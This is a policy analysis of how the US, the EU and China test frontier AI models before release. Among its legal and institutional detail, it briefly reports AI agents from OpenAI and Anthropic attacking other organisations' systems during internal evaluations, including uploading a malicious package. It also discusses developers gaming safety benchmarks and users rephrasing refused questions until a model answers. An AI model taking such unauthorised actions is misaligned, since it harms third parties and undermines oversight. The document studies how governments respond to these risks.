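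The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let organisations that run critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The order elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for this kind of help. It contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements over the choice.

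Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause stops agencies from using section 3 as the basis for a licence, but section 5 preserves their existing powers under other laws. The clause is therefore narrower than the bar on any mandatory federal licensing that Axios described. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export law when he told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5, so the clause did not protect the company.

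### The 90-day draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, alongside technology executives. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported the next day that the event was called off after a senior adviser and some of the executives objected hours beforehand. Citing press reports, the lobbying firm BGR identifies the adviser as David Sacks, who had previously run AI policy at the White House.

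The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30, but little else changed from the draft. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

Cooksey probably underrates the change. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after wide internal use began, which is less than half the length of a 90-day review. With a review that long, the company would have had to submit a much earlier version or hold back a finished one. A 30-day review fits into a normal release schedule, though it could still be too short for experiments that take weeks to run.

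### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

The framework did not yet exist in late June, when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that each developer was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that advises the president on science, wanted OpenAI to offer the model only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked a domestic developer to restrict a model before its launch.

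A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI rated all three versions of the model "high" for cyber risk and for biological and chemical risk, but said that none had reached "critical", the top level in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, seemed to lag slightly behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, while using about a third as many tokens. CAISI was reviewing the models at the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quartz (2026) cites.

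On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the launch with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. That Friday, OpenAI released the model only to the approved partners, as the White House had asked, but it said in a statement quoted by The Journal that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". Altman told employees that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

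He got it on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. When Axios reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was probably right about the law, since nobody has identified a rule that OpenAI would have broken by ignoring the request. But the government had helped choose OpenAI's customers, and a cabinet secretary had reportedly spoken of approval. Two weeks earlier, his department had taken a competitor's products off the market. OpenAI may have had reasons to agree besides fear of the same treatment, because it had already been working with officials on the release before Fable 5 went offline. Even so, its agreement is weak evidence that developers can comfortably refuse.

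### Pressures that take the place of legal force

After June, every developer knew that the Commerce Department was willing to use export controls against a model, and the head of its export bureau reminded them of this in July. Axios described the resulting pattern of case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy", which shaped the industry without stated rules. Under such a policy, a developer cannot easily tell which refusals the government will tolerate, so the cautious choice is to refuse nothing.

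The government is also a large customer. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, other developers saw what could happen to them if they fell out with the government. The threat is limited because officials want to use the best models themselves. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that within about two months the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and use Anthropic's new models.

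A company that stays out also risks its reputation. On 24 June the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models for review, as other leading developers were already doing (Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta was among the companies at the White House when officials presented the framework in August. Ropes & Gray expects this pressure to grow, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the accepted standard of care. A developer that skipped the review and then had an accident would have to explain why it had been less careful than its competitors.

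### Whether existing law allows compulsory testing

The administration has not said what law, if any, would let it require a test. A month before Trump signed the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the most likely laws in *Kicking the Tires* and concluded that none would give the government that power. Dean Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, and Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas.

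The analysis deals mostly with the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report their own test results. Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III lets the government use loan guarantees and grants to encourage production of critical goods. Neither title has much to do with examining a commercial product before its release.

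Title VII is more promising for the government because it lets the government gather information from companies, even by inspecting their "books, records and properties". An official could argue that a model is company property and that testing it counts as inspecting it. Ball and Frazier think this goes too far. In their view, Title VII mostly helps the government administer the rest of the act, and its inspections are for finding weak points in the supply chains the country would depend on in a war. They quickly dismiss two other laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to accept such stretched readings.

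They call their review preliminary, and it leaves out the export law that Lutnick used five weeks later. That law does not contradict their conclusion, since a power to restrict a product's distribution is different from a power to inspect it. In practice, though, the government can use the first power to obtain the second, as it did when Anthropic promised early access to future models in the settlement over Fable 5.

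Ball and Frazier recommended a voluntary test by CAISI two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, CISA could draw on an existing emergency fund to help local governments and businesses prepare. They thought developers would agree, partly to avoid headlines about having bypassed federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks, and partly because a voluntary arrangement was the best way to prevent a mandatory one. The order adopts a similar timetable but puts the NSA in charge of the standard. It also calls for classified evaluations instead of the "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations" they proposed.

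### What is known about the August framework

Officials met their deadline of 1 August. On Tuesday 4 August they presented the framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Only a handful of companies attended. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part would get the details. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials also said they would hold a public event later in the month to promote the framework.

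The public knows about the framework's contents only through unnamed people whom officials briefed. They told Axios that it applies to closed-source models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". The order had based coverage on cyber capability alone, so the reported wording might be broader. That wording also might not be enough to determine which models are covered without the classified threshold, which the briefed companies may not have seen either.

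During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit a version as close as possible to the one they planned to release. This keeps the government from testing one model while the company sells another, but the government sees the model late, after the developer's own staff may have used it for weeks.

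The reported rules would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals neglected what developers do with unreleased models internally, so this would be a real addition. It would also burden developers, who use their newest models to write code and do research. But the limit would apply only during the review. It would not have affected the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because they were running in an internal evaluation.

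The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. This gap is odd because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion also leaves out the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry Washington, although Chinese developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later.

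American companies disagree about who benefits from the exclusion. It spares developers of open models a month's wait, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has in some sense approved them. Companies that publish weights are also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

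The best-documented review since August is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated "critical" for cyber risk. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process". He was more positive than he had been about the GPT-5.6 review, though he had good reason to be polite because OpenAI was about to release the model.

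OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September. It released the model first to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. This broadly follows the order's sequence of government first, selected organisations next and the public last. But hospitals and utilities cannot repair much in a few days, so the continuing limit on cyber functions probably protects them more than the head start does. Neither account explains how long officials had the model, what they found or whether they helped choose the first users.

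Other models were going through the review by then, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in court on 1 September. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covers. He was also unsure whether it prevents developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

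### One agency as author and judge of the standard

Under the usual reading of the order, the NSA director has the final word on both the threshold and whether a model passes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because no outsider has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark overlooked an important kind of attack, the director's office would have to notice its own error.

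The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when the government authorises cloud services for its own use.

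An extra assessor would add time and expense to a review of only 30 days. The Federation replies that the cost is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and buildings. A bigger weakness is that the centres, though they do not need OpenAI's money, depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be good at finding technical errors but less able to resist a decision that the department wanted for non-technical reasons.

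Others would move the job out of the security agencies altogether. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on the subject, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But the NSA knows more than any civilian agency about how foreign states attack computer networks. CISA, a civilian agency, might have balanced the NSA's influence, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

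### How much needs to be secret

The case for classifying the benchmark is reasonable. The test problems could reveal which attacks the NSA worries about most, and perhaps which American defences it considers weak. A developer that knew the threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, similarly warned Axios, speaking about regulation in general, that developers could try to "game" its benchmarks.

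The order classifies only the benchmarking process, which does not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. Protect Democracy argues that the framework appears to be unclassified, since officials have described it to private companies. When Axios asked about this in August, a White House official did not dispute it, but replied that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. People defending the decision not to publish the framework also told Mitchell that the document was still evolving.

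Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, rightly told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which office approves it or how a hospital can become a trusted partner. Companies that don't already have this information need it to decide whether to take part. Some may stay out because they know too little about the process, which would leave the government with fewer models to test.

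On 9 September, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a progressive one. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but warned that rules known only to the largest developers could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The concern is plausible because the companies that saw the framework first can adapt their products to it and press for changes, while smaller competitors that have not read it cannot comment on it.

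Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also raises the concern that officials could use the process to reward friendly companies and punish others. On 7 August, the group asked four agencies for the framework's text and legal basis and the names of participating companies. It sued on 1 September after receiving nothing, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. But by the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

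### What a cyber threshold leaves out

Biden's 2023 order addressed AI safety broadly, while Trump's concentrates on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this as a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. A model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model under the order.

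The administration could answer that cyber risk was the urgent problem in spring 2026, after Mythos Preview, and that CAISI examines biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements. This is a fair reply about weapons but a weaker one about loss of control. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models on the internet between 9 and 13 July. A benchmark of cyber capability might well have shown that those models could take such actions, but it would not have measured how likely they were to do so without permission.

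The Congressional Research Service also notes that a major developer could decline to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find a problem. The review could also make government systems more attractive to spies, because those systems would hold sensitive details about the most powerful models.

### Delay and the race with China

Sacks made the best-known case against the new policy in late June, after the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. He recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and wrote that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he worried that limits on access would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors carried on. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, added that much of the progress in AI had come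 from developers rapidly overtaking one another.

How serious this drawback is depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is about four months, as AISI's results on single cyber challenges suggest, a 30-day review uses up about a quarter of it, and the 90 days in the May draft would have used three quarters. But a review delays sales more than research. OpenAI could keep working on its next model while it waited 13 days to sell GPT-5.6. The reported limits on employees' access would make a full review more disruptive, because they could slow research as well.

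Axios also cited two security evaluations which found that Chinese systems had already caught up on cybersecurity. If the evaluations are right, holding back an American model does little to limit attackers, who can download one that is just as good. That strengthens Sacks's argument against long delays, but it also makes it more urgent to give hospitals and utilities early access to the best models, as the trusted-partner stage is meant to do.

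Some of the investors and executives who complained in June objected more to the review's unpredictability than to the review itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but finds it "hard to build when there's a moving target".

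## The European Union's AI Act: legal duties and powers of access

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires any developer that offers its models in the EU to test the most powerful ones. The Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a model for testing and have it taken off the market. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, but the office doesn't have to test a model before release, and developers don't need its approval to release one.

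### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can also designate a model that has a comparable impact, based on factors such as its test results, its number of users and the tools it can operate.

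Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

Because the threshold is public, a developer can work out in advance whether the duties will apply. It may be unable to do this under Executive Order 14409, whose threshold is classified. But the Act's threshold counts computing operations, which are a better measure of a training run's size than of a model's danger. A model that was unusually good at hacking but trained with fewer operations than the threshold would not be subject to the duties until the Commission noticed and designated it.

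### What developers must do

Since 2 August 2025, a developer with a model in this class has had four duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented red-teaming.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that stem from the model's development.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
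- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The risks are broader than the cyber threats that define a covered model in the American order. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission also lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

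*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027, but did not delay enforcement against developers of frontier models. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of products that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Those products would include ChatGPT.

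### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or whether anyone else must take part. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published on 10 July 2025, is more detailed. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the Code can rely on it to show that they are meeting their duties.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a model report before release. The report describes the model, the tests and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report at release and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Officials may therefore not see the full safety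 case until three weeks after the model's release.

The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. A developer can skip independent tests for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe on that risk as one that has already been through the process. This spares developers from repeating everything for a minor update. A developer can also skip these tests if it looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

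A developer could qualify for the second exception by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. Apollo Research's complaint about its narrow assignment at OpenAI shows that evaluators and developers can disagree sharply about terms even after reaching an agreement. The Code limits this problem by requiring an early search for evaluators, but the developer still chooses and negotiates with them.

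Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta refused to sign, but it still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission has said that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

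### The AI Office's powers

Developers had these duties for a year before anybody could enforce them. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Before an evaluation, it must consult a board of the member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may appoint outside experts to do the testing and request access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state the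 reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

AISI needs no such justification to ask for a model, but a company can refuse. It is also unclear whether the AI Office could get everything that AISI now receives. Article 92 doesn't mention helpful-only variants like those OpenAI gave AISI. Its reference to other technical means may be broad enough to include them, but a developer that disagreed could challenge the Commission in court.

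Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

A developer that ignores any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies this ceiling to every offence, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1 per cent for withholding information or a model. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel the fine.

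On paper, the AI Act's process is much closer to the fair statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June than the letter that forced Claude Fable 5 offline. It is also likely to be slower, and nobody knows whether the Commission could get a dangerous model withdrawn within hours, as the Commerce Department did.

These articles do not oblige the AI Office to publish its test results, and Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets. The public could learn less from a compulsory European test than from AISI's voluntary reports.

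### A model's path to the European market

Suppose a California developer that has signed the Code plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It notifies the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold. It tests the model during and after training, adds safeguards, brings in outside evaluators if neither exception applies, and writes its report. The developer then decides for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable, sends the report to the AI Office and releases the model.

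The Act requires the developer to test its model, but government testing is optional. The AI Office may read the developer's report and do nothing, or it may ask questions, test the model or seek a recall. The developer never has to wait for a response, and the model stays on sale while the Office acts unless the developer withdraws it.

The AI Office might not be able to demand access to a model before its release. The definition of general-purpose AI models in Article 3(63) excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, this means Article 92 does not apply to unreleased models. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks arising from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. Under the literal reading, the AI Office would have no right under European law to the early access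 that AISI gets by agreement.

### The first months of enforcement

This question about unreleased models came up almost at once, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the AI Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

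Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exclusion covers both incidents, since they happened during testing. Others told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The argument for exclusion is stronger for a model that nobody outside the company had yet used. Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. If Anthropic had already supplied Mythos 5 to customers in Europe by then, it would be hard to call it a research model that had not reached the market. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the matter because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

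Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had used the mildest of them against the two companies and had not announced an evaluation or recall of any model.

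This caution is deliberate. The European Commission says that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail. The Office still sent formal questions soon. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most powerful models. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

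The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much testing. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The rest are responsible for many other parts of the Act. AISI, which does not have to enforce a law, has about 100 staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

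Outside contractors can fill some of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is small compared with AISI's annual budget, and contractors still need access to the models they are meant to test.

### How Europe got access to Mythos

AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement in April 2026. No EU body had access to the model at the time. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

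Anthropic offered ENISA access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to arrange a secure way to use the model. The two sides also negotiated how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, as Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports. On 12 June, the American export order cut off foreign users of Mythos 5.

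ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners received it, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). Anthropic granted this access after negotiation, though The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents the agreement as an early example of the AI Act at work. The power to demand a model belongs to the Commission. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence. ENISA's position is therefore closer to that of a bank or software company in Project Glasswing than to AISI's.

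### Whether legal power helped

Britain got better access to Mythos by asking than the EU did with a law. But this is weak evidence against legal powers, because the Commission had no power to compel anything for nearly four of the five months that Europe waited. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the powers took effect. The powers may have led Anthropic to provide access sooner, but the company had made its offer in late spring, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

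OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the law was not the main obstacle. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In September ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Both companies faced the same Act and the same fines, so the difference must have come from the companies or from the models and terms. Even so, OpenAI gave ENISA less than AISI gets, since there is no sign that ENISA had access to Astra before its release.

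Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, blames Europe's approach to regulation. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he argues that the American government can collaborate with developers, while the EU, with its compliance duties and penalties, is an adversary. A company might well hesitate to show a model to a body that can fine it, but ENISA cannot impose fines under the AI Act. Castro's account of the American government has also become less convincing since June, when it forced Anthropic's models offline and obtained a promise of more access.

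Location mattered more clearly, because Washington stopped an American company from serving foreigners. But location cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain is foreign too. AISI had staff from the intelligence agencies and a record of handling unreleased models securely, whereas the EU was still working out secure arrangements after Anthropic made its offer. AISI could also help developers in return by finding weaknesses in their safeguards, which it had done before, while the AI Office had no comparable record.

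A source told Techzine that Britain's AISI, which relies on developers' goodwill, did not receive Mythos 5.1 either. If that is right, AISI could do little except ask again. The Commission can demand access to a model covered by the Act and fine a developer that refuses. It has already sent formal questions after finding voluntary answers inadequate, which AISI has no power to do.

The Commission is also preparing to receive models more quickly. It is working with ENISA on a plan for structured access to advanced models, and with its own Joint Research Centre on a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Once the platform is running, developers will find it harder to cite security as a reason for delay.

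## China's required assessment before public release

Unlike the European Union, China makes developers wait for officials before releasing a model to its public. The company must assess the service's safety, let officials try it and obtain a filing number before launch. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that the authorities had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026. The assessment is mostly about keeping forbidden content out of a model's answers, and it hardly covers the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks that AISI and CAISI examine.

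### The rule and how officials apply it

Seven Chinese authorities jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still in force. A comprehensive AI law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but China had not enacted one by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and not to internal research and use, so they do not cover a model that only its developer is using.

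Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define the phrase. In practice, officials apply it to all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file under an older regulation on recommendation algorithms. That regulation gives companies ten working days after launch to file, but officials have made filing a condition of launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, describes a second, much harder procedure for large models, which developed alongside the ordinary algorithm registration. One of the lawyers explained that "practice started first".

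Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan wrote that officials would not accept a registration until the model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, and Pi and colleagues also classify the system as requiring approval before market entry. A company that launches without a filing risks a forced takedown and fines, and in extreme cases its managers could face criminal charges.

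### From application to launch

The company starts with the ordinary algorithm registration, which is fairly easy. It then submits its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, the questions it used to test the model and a report on its own security assessment for the large-model filing. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration can try the model before the public does. If officials don't like the results, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always make changes and try again.

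Officials don't publish what they test. Some of the sources Bit Wise interviewed thought provincial offices ran their own tests. Others thought those offices only forwarded documents to Beijing, and some lawyers had heard that outside agencies did the testing. All the insiders agreed that the content of the model's answers was the top priority. These interviews are more than two years old, but Pi and colleagues still describe repeated rounds of consultation and testing with local offices, and note that this part of the process has no explicit legal basis.

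It is hard to tell how long the process takes. Article 17 sets no deadline for officials, and the regulator lists only successful filings, so its figures don't show how long companies wait or how many give up. Some companies could spend a long time making changes and repeating tests.

A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can take a shorter route and register the product with the local office. Companies had registered 955 products this way by the end of October 2026. *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that helps companies with filings, says that changing a model's weights is much more likely to require the full procedure than changing its prompts.

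The system handles far more services than AISI or CAISI could. Full filings rose from 190 in August 2024 to 346 by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The total has more than tripled since. The authorities accepted 133 filings in September and October 2026, or about two a day, while AISI tested just over 30 systems in its first two years. At their pace, Chinese officials can't be examining each model in nearly as much depth as AISI does, and Pi and colleagues doubt that they can fully verify what companies submit.

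It is also unclear how often officials reassess a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change to an existing filing in those two months, although Chinese developers update their models often. Companies may file major new versions as new services. If they don't, most updates are probably released after only the company's own checks.

### What a model must do to pass

The tests come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but in practice companies need to meet it to get a filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

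A company has to build three banks of test questions, update them at least once a month and sample from them to test its model:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

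The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before filtering. Both people and automated tools check the answers. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and screen its training data. It can't use a source if more than 5 per cent of the material from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity, harming the country's image, and promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as defamation and invasion of privacy, and answers that are too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

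Some of this resembles what Western companies test for, and much of the discriminatory or defamatory content would cause legal trouble elsewhere too. But an American or British citizen may lawfully write something that harms the national image. The political requirements also go beyond banning topics. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept, so a company can't pass by training it to avoid politics.

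None of the 31 risks concerns a model's capabilities. An official could perhaps treat instructions for a biological weapon as content "endangering national security", but the test would only establish whether forbidden material appeared. It would not measure how much the answer helped a novice, whether the model could take over a company network, or whether it would deceive its operators. The standard does require companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models and vulnerabilities in their code, which helps protect the model from attackers but doesn't measure whether it could carry out cyberattacks.

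The pass marks also suit political content better than dangerous capabilities. A model may answer one in twenty of the questions it should refuse and still pass. If a user rephrased such a question 20 times, and each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one answer would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

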